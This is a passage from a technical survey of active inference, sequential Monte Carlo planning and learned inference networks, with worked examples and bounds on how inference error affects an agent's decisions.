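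The running example is an agent named Bob, who can eat or sleep and who prefers to feel fed. Bob can't observe his stomach directly, so he infers its state from a hormone level. Suppose the hormone reading is correct 99% of the time when his stomach is empty but only 80% of the time when it is full. The ambiguity, measured as entropy, is then 0.06 for an empty stomach and 0.50 for a full one. An agent that minimizes only ambiguity would choose not to eat, even though its model correctly predicts that eating leads to the outcome it supposedly prefers. In the three-option problem, such an agent would have no reason to choose one option over another, because it sees every end state clearly.

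Champion and colleagues suggest that such behavior may resemble the repetitive actions common in autism. This analogy is speculative, but the mathematical point doesn't depend on it. An approximation made for convenience removed the influence of the preferences the designer specified.

Kouw describes the opposite loss. Expected free energy averages over observations that haven't happened yet, so it isn't a Kullback–Leibler divergence and doesn't fit standard message passing. Adding the beliefs about observations to the free energy in the usual way could repair this, but if those beliefs match the model, the two terms for observations cancel exactly, which removes ambiguity and leaves only risk. Such an agent would pursue its preferences but have no reason to look for information.

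### Scoring plans and scoring policies

Traditional active inference scores each fixed sequence of actions by its expected free energy. Like marginal MAP planning, it therefore leaves out the benefit of the agent's future reactions. This weakness is especially serious in active inference because much of the value of information comes from acting on it later.

To measure the effect, Nuijten and colleagues adapted the knob test of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues into a "Reactivity Maze" with an uncertain goal. The agent moves among five positions, two of which could be the goal. A cue reveals which one it is, but leaving the cue puts the agent at a random position, so the move that reaches the goal depends on where the agent lands. The reward is 1 for finishing at the goal and −1 for finishing at any of the other four positions. As in the original test, the agent can instead turn down the knob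 and take a safe reward of 0.33.

With the knob at its maximum, a trip to the cue has an expected reward of −0.6 if the agent has to fix its last move in advance, because it then ends up at the goal one time in five. If the last move can depend on the agent's position but not on what the cue revealed, the agent can reach either possible goal but has to guess between them, so the expected reward is 0. If the last move can depend on both, the expected reward is 1. The expected reward alone justifies visiting the cue instead of taking the safe option only in this last case.

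Nuijten and colleagues ran five agents for 200 episodes each:

| Agent | Mean reward | Visited the cue | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal inference | 0.33 | 0% | 0% |
| Planning inference | 0.18 | 0% | 17% |
| Expected free energy of fixed plans | 0.56 | 66% | 61% |
| Sophisticated inference | 0.96 | 100% | 94% |
| Variational agent with epistemic priors | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

*Sophisticated inference* searches a tree of possible futures and works out how the agent's beliefs would change along each branch, so the agent can anticipate both an observation and its response to it. The variational agent instead infers a joint distribution over states and actions, then derives a policy from it that depends on the current state. Its model also includes *epistemic priors*, extra factors that reproduce the ambiguity and novelty terms of expected free energy.

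Within a single plan, the variational agent's policy can respond to its position but not to what the cue revealed. The novelty term makes up for this by giving the observation a value of its own. After seeing the cue, the agent updates its beliefs, replans and goes to the goal. Planning inference allows the same kind of policy but has no novelty term, so the agent using it never visited the cue. It earned even less than the marginal-inference agent, which always took the safe payoff. The agent that scores fixed plans has a reason to seek information but doesn't expect to be able to react to it, and it skipped the cue in about a third of its episodes.

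In a T-maze with deterministic transitions, all three agents that valued information visited the cue and found the reward in all 200 episodes. The other two went straight to an arm and found the reward about half the time. The difference between plans and policies therefore had no effect there, as the theory predicts.

The results also show that factorized beliefs need not impair planning. In the Reactivity Maze, Nuijten and colleagues stored a separate distribution for each time step but let each state depend on the previous state and action. This keeps the dependencies that mean-field beliefs remove, and the number of stored values grows only linearly with the length of the plan. The same factorization let them run the variational agent in a larger environment, where it had to find a key and open a door while seeing only a small area around itself. It succeeded in 89% of 100 episodes, the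 same rate as planning inference, while marginal inference succeeded in 4%. The existing implementations of fixed-plan scoring and sophisticated inference couldn't handle so many states.

### Separating the corrections

In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten and colleagues show that using the epistemic priors is equivalent to adding entropy terms to the free energy, so each part of the agent's objective can be switched on separately. They start with the free energy of a model that includes preferences. Minimizing this alone gives marginal inference. The agent minimizes the total, so a term with a plus sign discourages entropy and a term with a minus sign encourages it.

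| Term added at each step | Effect |
|---|---|
| + H(action given previous state) | Removes the bonus for random actions and gives planning inference |
| − H(next state given previous state and action) | Favors plans with more varied results |
| + 2 H(observation given state and parameters) − H(observation given state) | Penalizes ambiguity and rewards novelty |

The last row has a factor of two because H(observation given state and parameters) enters twice. Ambiguity contributes it once. Subtracting novelty adds it again, because novelty is the amount by which knowing the parameters would reduce uncertainty about the observation.

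Putting these terms into a message-passing algorithm is awkward because they depend on the beliefs the algorithm computes. Nuijten and colleagues introduce an auxiliary distribution for each conditional entropy and optimize it together with the beliefs. At a solution, the auxiliary distribution equals the corresponding belief, so this step adds no error. But the terms have opposite signs, so the algorithm has to minimize over some quantities while maximizing over others, and the usual convergence guarantees for belief propagation don't apply. To keep the updates stable, the researchers slow them down by an amount chosen separately for each environment. The free energy then typically levels off within 150 rounds.

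They tested five methods in the three grid worlds where value belief propagation had improved little on ordinary belief propagation. Those two methods are the baselines. The "alternating" method, an earlier algorithm from the same group, recalculates the epistemic priors between rounds of belief propagation and has no novelty term.

| Method | Frozen lake: success | Rocks: average reward | Monster cave: success |
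|---|---|---|---|
| Belief propagation | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Value belief propagation | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| With the next-state term | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Alternating method | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| All terms | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

In the frozen lake task, the agent can use one step to switch on a scanner that makes all later observations nearly perfect. States with the scanner on are less ambiguous, so a penalty for ambiguity is enough to make the agent use it. The two methods with this penalty do equally well.

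In the rock world, three rocks are each either valuable or harmful. The agent can check a rock from a distance, but this gives only one noisy reading and doesn't improve its senses afterward. The ambiguity term therefore gives it no reason to check, but the novelty term does. The agent with all the terms collected 98.7% of the good rocks. Every other agent walked straight to the exit for a reward of 1. This is the best choice for an agent that won't check, because collecting an unknown rock loses reward on average.

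An agent wouldn't need a novelty bonus to check rocks if it could plan to collect a rock only after a good reading, because the readings would be valuable for the reward they lead to. The novelty term is an imperfect substitute for a policy that can depend on future observations, because it rewards learning about the parameters even when the agent can't use what it learns.

The monster cave is harder because a scan makes the agent's observations more accurate for only one step, and a breeze indicates that a pit is nearby but not where it is. Even with all the terms, the agent fails more often than it succeeds. The next-state term helps in the cave but not on the lake, which Nuijten and colleagues attribute to the random slips in the cave's dynamics.

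The alternating method differs from the full method in two ways: it has no novelty term, and it recalculates its priors outside the main optimization. The missing novelty term is enough to explain its failure in the rock world. In the cave, however, it did much worse than the method with just the first two corrections, which has no novelty term either. This suggests that how an agent calculates the terms can matter as well as which terms it includes.

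These corrections don't guarantee that the agent treats risk sensibly. Nuijten and colleagues say the planning correction makes the agent maximize expected reward, but this is true only if the agent's beliefs about the dynamics match the model. In the three-option example, ambiguity and novelty are zero, so only the first two corrections matter. If the agent can choose its beliefs about the outcome, the best ones are proportional to the square root of p(x | a) exp(λr). At λ = 1, the agent believes it has an 88% chance of winning if it goes left, compared with 98% under exact conditioning and 50% in reality. For going right, the believed chance falls only from 99.96% under exact conditioning to 98%. The agent values right at 7.74, left at 3.56 and down at 1.00, so it still goes right.

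### An information demand that can switch off

Kouw does hold beliefs about the dynamics and the observations equal to the model's. The plan is then the only thing left to infer, and the Bethe free energy contains no reward for gathering information. Kouw adds one as a constraint: the agent's observations must be expected to provide at least a certain amount of information about hidden states and parameters. The required amount is the entropy of the preference prior. The resulting distribution over plans is

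q(u) ∝ p(u) exp( E[log preference] + γ × information )

with both terms added up over the steps of the plan. The designer doesn't set the weight γ. The algorithm finds the value that satisfies the constraint. If the agent already expects enough information without trying, γ is zero and it has no drive to explore. If no plan can provide enough, γ rises to a cap, which Kouw sets at 1,000. At γ = 1, the agent is identical to one that minimizes expected free energy.

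In the three-option example, the information from each option is the entropy of its outcome: 0.33 for right, 0.69 for left and 0 for down. With λ = 1, almost all of the preference prior is on the payoff of 10, so its entropy is only 0.02. The agent easily gains that much information, so γ is zero and it goes left with a probability of 58%. With λ = 0.1, the preference prior is much flatter and its entropy is 1.52, which is more information than any option can provide. The weight γ therefore reaches the cap, and the agent always goes left because left has the least predictable outcome. It would do so even if left paid −4 instead of 4.

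An agent with a weaker preference for reward seeks information more strongly. A reader told that an agent has mild preferences would probably not expect it to ignore them.

Kouw's main test is a grid where one of two goals holds a reward, and a cue at the end of a dead-end corridor reveals which one. The constrained agent visited the cue in all 200 trials and reached the right goal in 84% of them. It failed when it dithered in the corridor, where its six-step plans were too short to reach a goal. An agent that minimized ordinary expected free energy never visited the cue and reached the right goal in 45% of trials.

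The constraint helps less than it appears to from these numbers. No plan could provide as much information as the constraint required, so γ was at its cap and the agent sought as much information as it could. When Kouw rewrote the ordinary agent's preferences to make losses worse than waiting, that agent also visited the cue every time and reached the right goal in 199 of the 200 trials. How a designer specifies preferences can therefore affect exploration as much as the choice between these two methods.

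In a separate experiment, Kouw varied the demand, basing it only on the preference for reward. When the demand was low, γ was zero and the agent gambled on a goal without looking at the cue. As the demand rose, γ passed 1 and then reached the cap, and the agent switched to visiting the cue on every trial.

In another task, the agent could investigate one of two things on each trial, either a cue to the location of that trial's reward or a gate whose destination never changed. The constrained agent tried the gate for the first 29 trials and chose the right goal in 34% of them. It then knew the gate well enough to switch to the cue, and was right every time afterward. An ordinary expected free energy agent that also valued learning about the gate switched after trial 15 and was right 95.5% of the time overall, compared with 90.5% for the constrained agent.

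Kouw's agent still scores fixed sequences of actions and replans after each step. It can be made to look for information, but its scores don't include the benefit of being able to choose different actions after different observations.

### When Bethe beliefs are exact

Bethe beliefs are exact on tree-shaped models, and Gottwald and Braun note that models in the active inference literature usually have this shape. A chain of states, each depending only on the previous state and the latest action, is a tree if the agent knows the rules of the environment. In such a model, the objections to mean-field beliefs don't apply to Bethe beliefs.

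The model stops being a tree when the agent is uncertain about something that affects several steps. An unknown map, for example, influences what the agent will see at every step. Two successive observations are connected both through the states between them and through the map, which creates a loop. These situations matter most in active inference, because an agent that already knows its environment has no parameters to learn.

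Kouw and Nuijten et al. both deal with the loops by holding the agent's beliefs about the parameters fixed while it plans. In Kouw's model, this cuts every loop and makes the Bethe free energy exact for the restricted beliefs. But the agent then evaluates each future observation as if it had learned nothing from the earlier ones. Suppose a cue fully reveals which of two equally likely maps is correct. One look provides log 2, or 0.69, nats of information. A plan to look twice scores 1.39, although the second look teaches the agent nothing. Replanning limits the damage, because the agent updates its beliefs after the first real look and then expects no more information from the cue. The inflated score can still affect whether the agent goes to the cue at all.

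Loops also appear in factored problems, where fixing the parameters doesn't remove them. The agent must then either treat the whole state as a single variable, which soon requires too much memory, or accept the errors of the Bethe approximation. The three grid worlds don't test this choice, because they were small enough for Nuijten and colleagues to evaluate every factor of the model exactly. They leave open how the entropy corrections behave when combined with mean-field or other restricted beliefs.

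## Finite samples, limited computation and learned inference networks

An agent can simulate a limited number of possible futures, instead of storing a table of beliefs, and use the results to choose an action. This requires only a simulator, and with enough samples the agent's estimates approach the exact values. But real agents stop after tens or thousands of samples, and the number they take can change which action they choose.

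### Weighted trajectories

In the simplest version, the agent simulates K trajectories, called *particles*. It draws the actions from its prior and the results from its model, then gives each trajectory the weight exp(λ × total reward). The estimated posterior probability of an action is the share of the total weight on trajectories that begin with that action. The agent may instead draw its actions from a different distribution, the *proposal*. To correct for this, it multiplies each trajectory's weight by the prior probability of the trajectory's actions and divides by their probability under the proposal.

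A few trajectories can end up with nearly all the weight. The usual measure of this is the *effective sample size*:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

The effective sample size equals K, the number of trajectories, when all weights are the same, and falls to 1 when a single trajectory dominates. Suppose the agent simulates each option in the three-option example ten times and gets exactly the expected results: one win for right, five for left, and ten payoffs of 1 for down. The effective sample size of the 30 trajectories is 1.03 at λ = 1, where the single win for right has 98.6% of the weight, and 27.7 at λ = 0.1.

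An estimate that depends on one trajectory is fragile. There is a 35% chance that ten simulations of right include no win. Without a win, and with the other results unchanged, the estimated probability of right drops from 98.6% to 3%, and that of left rises to 88%.

### How the sample budget changes the choice

One simple agent simulates each option K times, averages exp(reward) for each, and takes the option with the highest average. Each simulated win for right adds exp(10), or about 22,026, to that option's total. With K = 50, a single win adds about 441 to the average for right, while the average for left can never exceed 54.6. For every K up to about 400, the agent therefore goes right if it simulates at least one win, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9ᴷ. The table compares this agent with one that averages the reward itself.

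| Simulations per option (K) | Averaging exp(reward): right / left / down | Mean reward | Averaging reward: right / left / down | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% / 45% / 45% | 1.45 | 10% / 45% / 45% | 1.45 |
| 3 | 27% / 64% / 9% | 1.64 | 24% / 67% / 9% | 1.67 |
| 10 | 65% / 35% / under 0.1% | 1.35 | 17% / 80% / 3% | 1.80 |
| 50 | 99.5% / 0.5% / under 0.1% | 1.01 | 3% / 97% / under 0.1% | 1.97 |

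With one simulation per option, the two agents make the same choices, because taking the exponential doesn't change which of three numbers is largest. With more simulations, the first agent gambles more, because its estimates approach those of an exact posterior that favors the gamble. Its mean reward peaks at three simulations per option and then falls below 1.33, the mean reward of random choice. The second agent goes right slightly more often at first, about 25% of the time at K = 4, but then settles on left.

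The logarithm of the first agent's estimate changes in the same way. With one simulation, it equals the simulated reward, so over many runs it averages 1 for right, the true expected reward. It averages 5.23 at K = 10 and 7.56 at K = 50, and approaches the exact value of 7.70 as K grows. A small sample therefore weakens the bias toward gambles that the exponential creates.

This matters for anyone who tests an agent with less computation than it will later use. Suppose going right gave a reward of 20 with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The expected reward would be only 0.02, but exact conditioning at λ = 1 would still strongly favor going right. The first agent would go right about 5% of the time with 50 simulations per option and more than 99% of the time with 5,000, although its rewards, model and decision rule would be unchanged.

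None of this happens if the dynamics are deterministic, because every simulation of an option then gives the same result. More samples can still help by letting the agent try more action sequences.

### The best of several noisy estimates

Averaging rewards gives an unbiased estimate of each option's value, but the estimate for the chosen option is biased upward because the agent tends to choose options whose simulations happened to go well. With one simulation per option, the estimate for the chosen option averages 3.25, while its actual reward averages only 1.45. With ten simulations per option the figures are 2.14 and 1.80, and with 50 they are 2.01 and 1.97.

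Comparing more options makes this bias worse. If several options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the option with the highest estimate among three is overestimated by 0.85 on average. The average overestimate is 1.54 with ten options and 2.51 with 100. An agent that uses extra computation to compare more options can therefore become more overconfident, whereas running more simulations of each option reduces the bias. In a problem with many steps, the inflated value of a later choice also enters the estimate for the earlier action that leads to it.

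Small samples can also miss rare disasters. For example, an agent might choose between a certain −0.5 and the earlier option, which yields 0 with 99% probability and −100 otherwise. The certain loss is better on average, but if the agent averages ten simulated rewards from the risky option, it sees no disaster 90% of the time and takes the risk. With 100 simulations, it still does so 37% of the time. An observer could easily mistake this for a taste for risk, but the behavior would disappear with enough samples, unlike the preference for the same option under exact conditioning.

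### Sequential Monte Carlo

Longer plans make the weights more uneven, because the agent multiplies each trajectory's weight by a new factor at every step. Suppose each step gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability and λ = 1. With many particles, each step reduces the effective sample size to about 82% of its previous value. 1,024 particles are then equivalent to about 389 equally weighted ones after 5 steps, and to fewer than 5 after 28 steps.

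*Sequential Monte Carlo* counters this by discarding weak trajectories during planning:

1. The agent extends every particle by one step, drawing an action from the proposal and a next state from the model.
2. It updates each particle's weight using the reward at that step and any correction for the proposal.
3. If the effective sample size has fallen below a threshold, it *resamples*: it draws K particles with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and makes the weights equal again.

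The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes resampling every few steps, regardless of the effective sample size. When the agent reaches its planning depth, it traces each remaining particle back to its first action and uses these particles to estimate each first action's probability.

Resampling also causes a problem called *path degeneracy*. Each round copies some particles and drops others, so the survivors come from fewer and fewer of the original particles. With four particles, two survivors have at most a 32% chance of coming from different original particles after four rounds of resampling, and at most a 1% chance after 16. This happens even if every trajectory is equally good. An agent that plans far ahead can therefore look certain about its first action because resampling has discarded the alternatives.

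*Trust-Region Twisted Policy Improvement* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by keeping a running value for each first action. At each step, the method adds the logarithm of the average change in weight among the particles that still descend from that action. If none remain, the action keeps its last value instead of dropping to zero. In the paper's experiments with four particles, increasing the planning depth from 4 to 16 steps lowered the final performance of an agent that used only the surviving particles, but not that of the agent with running values.

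Their planner also uses a learned value function V to judge trajectories before the rewards arrive. With λ included in the rewards, the weight update is

new weight = old weight × p(a | s)/q(a | s) × exp(r) × E[exp V(s′)] / exp V(s)

Here q is the proposal. The last fraction compares the agent's prospects after the action with its prospects before it, so a trajectory that is well placed but has not yet earned any reward can survive resampling.

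This update draws next states from the real model and does not favor a trajectory because it landed in a lucky state. But it averages exp V(s′), so it still favors risky actions, as exact conditioning does. De Vries and colleagues state a theorem that the posterior policy earns at least as much expected reward as the prior policy. This can fail when outcomes are random, as in the three-option example.

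### Performance against particle count

Robot controllers are a useful test of sample budgets because they have to plan quickly and repeatedly. *Sampling-based Model Predictive Control as Sequential Monte Carlo Inference* (Garrett, Yan and Kingston, 2026) shows that several well-known controllers differ mainly in their proposal, their threshold for resampling, and their rule for turning weighted trajectories into a plan. For example, *predictive sampling* follows the trajectory with the highest weight, while *model predictive path integral control* follows the weighted average. The experiments use deterministic dynamics, so they measure how well a controller searches but not its attitude to risk.

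In one simulated task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block past an obstacle to a target position. The researchers tested each number of particles in 128 random arenas. Most standard controllers propose small random changes to the current plan. The best of these succeeded 81% of the time with 2,048 particles. A custom proposal that mixes steps toward the block, moves to a new position around it, and random steps succeeded 96% of the time with 16 particles. This proposal uses human knowledge of the task, so the result doesn't show that 16 particles are enough in general.

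At this small budget, resampling reduced the same controller's success rate from 96% to 64%. Resampling helped with 1,024 particles in a different task, where a simulated vehicle had to plan a route through obstacles. For plans of 28 segments, it reduced the collision rate of predictive sampling from 95% to 66% and the median final distance to the goal from 8.6 to 2.2. For plans of 5 segments, the collision rate fell from 12% to 3%.

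The *cross-entropy method*, which averages a small group of the best trajectories, shows how an approximation can satisfy one part of an objective while failing another. Without resampling, it ended closest to the goal on the longest routes, with a median distance of 1.3, but collided on 98% of the maps. It had the same cost function as the other methods, although someone who saw only its routes might conclude that its designer had given it little reason to avoid obstacles.

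Over 20 trials on a real robot arm, predictive sampling succeeded 90% of the time with the custom proposal and 10% with the standard one. With the custom proposal, using the weighted average of the trajectories instead of the highest-weight trajectory lowered success to 75%. Garrett and colleagues conclude that the proposal and resampling matter more than the rule for combining trajectories. In the simulated tests with many obstacles, changing the proposal had by far the largest effect.

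In reinforcement learning, de Vries and colleagues compared their planner with an earlier sequential Monte Carlo planner on simulated robots and discrete puzzles, repeating each training run 30 times. When limited to 16 simulated steps per decision (four particles looking four steps ahead), their planner learned faster and reached higher returns. With higher limits for both, the earlier planner often came close. Results were best when the number of particles and the planning depth increased together.

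### Networks that learn to infer

The planners described so far carry out a new calculation in every state. Millidge, Tschantz and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, call this *iterative* inference and contrast it with *amortized* inference, in which a network learns to output the result directly. Training the network takes a lot of computation, but using it afterward takes little. Soft actor-critic uses amortized inference, since its policy network turns a state into a distribution over actions in a single calculation.

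The two approaches maximize different quantities. If L(q, s) is the variational lower bound for distribution q in state s, then

- iterative inference chooses q to maximize L(q, s) in the current state;
- amortized inference chooses the network's parameters φ to maximize the average of L(f_φ(s), s) over the training states, where f_φ(s) is the network's output.

A network of limited size may only be able to improve its output distributions in some states by making them worse in others. The resulting loss in a state, compared with the best distribution from the same family for that state, is the *amortization gap*. It adds to any error from restricting the family.

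Suppose, for example, that 10% of training uses a version of the three-option problem in which left never pays, and that the network can't distinguish this version from the normal one. With the dynamics held fixed and λ = 1, the best single policy goes left 53% of the time. In the normal version, the ideal is 58%, and the gap in L is only 0.005. In the rare version, the ideal is 16%, and the gap is 0.37, more than 70 times as large. The average gap over training is 0.04, which is a poor guide to the network's behavior in the rare version.

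If the rare version never appears in training, the training objective doesn't penalize the network for getting it wrong. A network that carries over its normal policy will go left 58% of the time and earn 0.42 on average, half what it would earn with correct inference. Training constrains a network's outputs only in the states it covers, so the gap can grow in unfamiliar states, although it may not if the network has learned a pattern that still applies.

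Iterative refinement starts with the network's answer and improves it for the current state. In the rare version, a few simulations would show that left never gives a reward. Millidge and colleagues suggest using this extra computation only in states where the network's estimate is known to be poor, though they don't test the idea. The agent would need a way to recognize such states. Refinement also relies on the world model, so it can't correct a policy if that model wrongly predicts that left gives a reward.

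De Vries (2026), in *Approximate Bayes-Optimal Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, similarly argues for computing at decision time to reduce the amortization gap. He points to Monte Carlo tree search, which works with a network's estimates and contributed to computers' success at Go. His own planners use sequential Monte Carlo instead, because it runs more efficiently in parallel.

A network can also help the sampler by proposing actions or estimating later rewards. *Critic Sequential Monte Carlo* (Lioutas, Lavington and colleagues, 2022) uses learned value estimates to screen many candidate actions with little computation. This is especially useful when an agent must satisfy strict constraints that apply only occasionally, because without such estimates the particle weights may not reflect a coming violation until it is too late to avoid it.

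Relying entirely on the learned values can make planning worse. De Vries and colleagues limited how far the proposal could move from the learned policy toward the action with the highest estimated value. On average across their tasks, an intermediate limit worked better than either extreme, but the best limit depended heavily on the task. Favoring high estimated values helped most when the planner had few particles.

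A network trained on a planner's choices can reproduce the effects of that planner's sample budget. If trained to copy the agent that averages exp(reward), the network would go right 65% of the time if the agent used 10 simulations per option and 99.5% of the time if the agent used 50, even though the network runs no simulations itself.

### Sampling in human choice

Some psychologists think people also make decisions from a small number of samples. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) asks how many samples are worth taking when each one takes time. It considers choices between two actions, one of which is correct. The decision-maker draws possible states of the world from an exact posterior and picks the action that is correct in most of them.

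If the better action is correct with probability 0.7, an agent with perfect inference is right 70% of the time. An agent that acts on one sample is right 58% of the time, and one that follows the majority of three samples is right 61% of the time. If every value of that probability is equally likely, average accuracy is 50% for guessing, 67% for one sample, 70% for three and 75% for perfect inference. The first sample therefore provides two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing.

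Taking more samples also leaves less time for other decisions. When correct choices earn 1 and errors lose 1, Vul and colleagues found that one sample is best if acting takes less than about ten times as long as drawing a sample. Letting the decision-maker stop early when the samples agreed barely changed the best average number of samples. A person who makes many quick, fairly poor decisions can therefore earn more over time than one who deliberates carefully.

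They connected this analysis to existing experiments. In one, more than 100 people learned to sort objects into two categories. The group's average answers closely matched a Bayesian model that weighs all possible sorting rules, but each person seemed to use only one or a few rules. In another, people predicted quantities such as how long a cake would bake. The median answer was close to the Bayesian prediction, and the spread of individual answers resembled that of samples from the posterior.

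Mozer, Pashler and Homaei objected that such group averages don't show that individuals reason in a Bayesian way. They reproduced the results of the prediction study with a simple heuristic that gives each person only a sample of cases. In their view, an account that needs just two samples per person is qualitatively different from Bayesian inference. Vul and colleagues replied that taking a few samples can be a sensible way to approximate Bayesian inference when time is limited. Both accounts predict similar group averages, so those averages can't distinguish between them.

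The argument for taking one sample also assumes that all errors are equally bad. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu) considers choices where a rare outcome matters far more than the others. Its example is Russian roulette, with a reward of 1 for surviving and −1 billion for dying. Someone who simulates outcomes at their true frequency needs 51 samples to refuse to play at least 99.99% of the time. They would need almost 700,000 samples to have an even chance of simulating a one-in-a-million disaster at least once.

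Under the hypothesis of *utility-weighted sampling*, people simulate extreme outcomes more often than these outcomes occur. The chance of imagining an outcome is proportional to its probability multiplied by how far its utility is from a reference point, such as the average of past outcomes. To compensate, the decision-maker gives extreme outcomes less weight in the final estimate. With few samples this estimate is still biased, but it varies much less than if outcomes were sampled by probability alone. In Russian roulette, a decision-maker who draws one sample this way refuses to play at least 99.99% of the time.

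For a choice between two options, the method samples pairs of outcomes in proportion to their probability multiplied by the difference in utility. The agent then chooses the option that does better in more of the sampled pairs. When it compares right with left in the three-option example, right wins the prize in 31% of the sampled pairs, although its real chance is 10%. Left does better in the other 69%, so the agent chooses left 69% of the time with one sample and 83% of the time with five. More sampling moves this agent toward the option with the higher expected reward because the method corrects for sampling extreme outcomes too often. The agent that averages exp(reward) doesn't make this correction.

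To test the idea, Lieder and colleagues recruited 100 people online and excluded 22 who failed attention checks. Participants estimated how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015 and rated how extreme each event was. Estimates tended to be more inflated for more extreme events, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across 37 events. Participants overestimated murder by a factor of 159 and underestimated how many people had moved home by 52%. Across individual judgments, the correlation was only 0.14. Participants rated serious injury or illness among the five most extreme events, but their average estimate for it was slightly too low.

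The correlation doesn't show that people overestimated events because the events were extreme. Murder also gets a lot of media coverage, which earlier research had linked to overestimation. It is also rare, and people may overestimate small numbers in general. Lieder and colleagues cite stronger evidence from experiments in which extreme and moderate outcomes occurred equally often. Participants remembered the extreme outcomes more, overestimated how often they had happened and gave them more weight in later choices.

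## How much inference error a decision can tolerate

An agent can have wrong beliefs and still choose the correct action. In the three-option example, an agent that maximizes expected reward still goes left if it thinks going right wins 15% of the time, when the true rate is 10%. Whether an error changes the choice depends on how much the options differ in value and how much reward depends on the outcomes the agent has misjudged.

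### A bound for a single decision

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For example, believing that right wins with probability 0.15 instead of 0.10 is an error of 0.05.

Suppose that, for every action, the agent's beliefs about the outcome are within a total variation distance ε of the true odds. Let R be the span of the rewards, meaning the highest possible reward minus the lowest. The agent takes the action with the highest expected reward under its beliefs. It then loses at most 2Rε compared with the best action, for the following reasons:

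1. Changing the true odds into the believed ones moves at most ε of probability from some outcomes to others. Moving probability changes the reward by at most R per unit, so the agent misjudges each action's expected reward by at most Rε.
2. In the worst case, the agent undervalues the best action a by Rε and overvalues another action b by Rε.
3. The agent chooses b only if b looks at least as good as a. The true value of b is therefore at most 2Rε below that of a.

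Writing V for true values and V̂ for believed ones, the same argument is

V(a) − V(b) = [V(a) − V̂(a)] + [V̂(a) − V̂(b)] + [V̂(b) − V(b)] ≤ Rε + 0 + Rε

The *action gap* is how much better the best action is than the second best. If the gap is larger than 2Rε, the agent always chooses the best action. In the three-option example, the gap is 1 and R is 10, so the agent will go left if ε is below 0.05.

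The true limit is higher if the agent knows which payoffs each option can give. Left's payoffs span only 4, so errors of size ε can narrow the gap between left and right by at most 14ε, and the agent goes left for any ε below 0.071. If the agent misjudges only the right option, its choice doesn't change until it overestimates the chance of winning by 0.1.

An agent that samples its action has no threshold below which inference error is harmless, because any error that shifts probability from the best action to a worse one lowers its average reward.

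Most inference algorithms limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead of the total variation distance. The total variation distance is at most √(KL/2) (*Pinsker's inequality*), so a divergence below 0.005 for every option guarantees that the agent goes left. This limit is very cautious, since raising the believed chance of winning from 10% to 20% takes a divergence of 0.044, about nine times as much.

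Plummer (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation*, replaces such bounds with an exact distance. The designer first decides how much expected loss is acceptable. The distance to failure is the smallest KL(q ‖ current beliefs) among beliefs q that would make an unacceptable action look best. If the agent starts with the correct odds and no loss is acceptable, the distance in the three-option example is 0.034. The smallest change that misleads the agent raises right's chance of winning to 17% and lowers left's to 44%, which makes both options look worth 1.74. If a loss of 1 is acceptable, the distance is infinite, because no option is more than 1 worse than left.

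This distance measures how hard it is to change the agent's decision, not how likely the agent is to be right. When the beliefs form a bell curve and the task is to estimate a number, Plummer's formula divides by the variance, so halving the curve's width makes the distance four times as large, even if the agent has no good reason to be so confident. Calculating the distance also requires knowing which actions are acceptable under the exact posterior, which the agent usually can't compute.

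### How conditioning on success changes the tolerance

An agent that conditions exactly on success compares the average of exp(λ × reward) for each action. At λ = 1, this average is 27.8 for left and 1 + 22,025p for right, where p is the believed chance of winning with right. The agent therefore prefers right once p exceeds about 0.12%, whereas an agent that maximizes expected reward would prefer right only if p exceeded 20%.

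The true chance of 10% is so far above the lower threshold that the exactly conditioned agent would still go right if it underestimated the chance by a factor of 80, so improving its estimate doesn't help. If the prize didn't exist, the agent would be very sensitive to overestimates, because giving the prize a probability of just 0.2% would make it go right and earn nothing. The threshold also depends on the reward scale, falling from 14% at λ = 0.1 to less than one in 100 million at λ = 3.

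The general bound still holds if exponentiated rewards replace ordinary ones, but it becomes much less useful. In the version without a prize, left scores 25.1 higher than down on this scale, while the outcomes the agent might believe in still span 22,025. The bound then guarantees the agent's choice only for ε below 0.0006, whereas the threshold for expected reward is still 0.05.

### Errors over many steps

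Suppose the agent makes T decisions, the rewards at each step span a range of R, and the agent's probabilities for the next state are within ε of the true ones for every state and action. We can bound the effect on a policy's value by replacing the agent's probabilities with the true ones one step at a time. The replacement at step t affects only the rewards from that step on. Their total can vary by at most R(T − t + 1), so the expected total changes by at most εR(T − t + 1).

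Adding this up over all the steps gives RεT(T + 1)/2. As before, the agent may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one it chooses, so it loses at most

RεT(T + 1)

This bound equals the earlier 2Rε for one decision and is 55 times as large for ten. With ε = 0.05 and 20 or more decisions, it exceeds RT, the most the agent could lose, and so guarantees nothing. If the agent receives its only reward at the end, the range of the remaining reward is always R, and the bound grows more slowly, as 2RεT.

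*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) shows the same quadratic growth for agents that treat several different states as one. Its bound is tight up to a constant factor, so errors can accumulate this quickly in the worst case. The agent does better if its errors partly cancel or if it rarely visits the states it is wrong about.

### Fitting the approximation to the decision

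Some errors matter much more than others of the same size. Suppose an agent in the three-option example believes that right never wins. Its belief has a divergence KL(q ‖ p) of 0.105 from the true odds, but the agent still goes left and loses nothing. If it believes that right wins 21% of the time, the divergence is only 0.053, yet the agent goes right and loses 1 on average.

This is the motivation for *loss-calibrated inference*, introduced by Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011), in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*. Bayesian decision-making normally has two separate stages: the agent computes a posterior, then picks the action with the lowest expected loss. The separation does no harm if the posterior is exact. If the posterior is approximate, the choice of approximation should take the loss into account. They measure the quality of an approximation q by

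d(p ‖ q) = (expected loss under p of the action that looks best under q) − (lowest expected loss under p)

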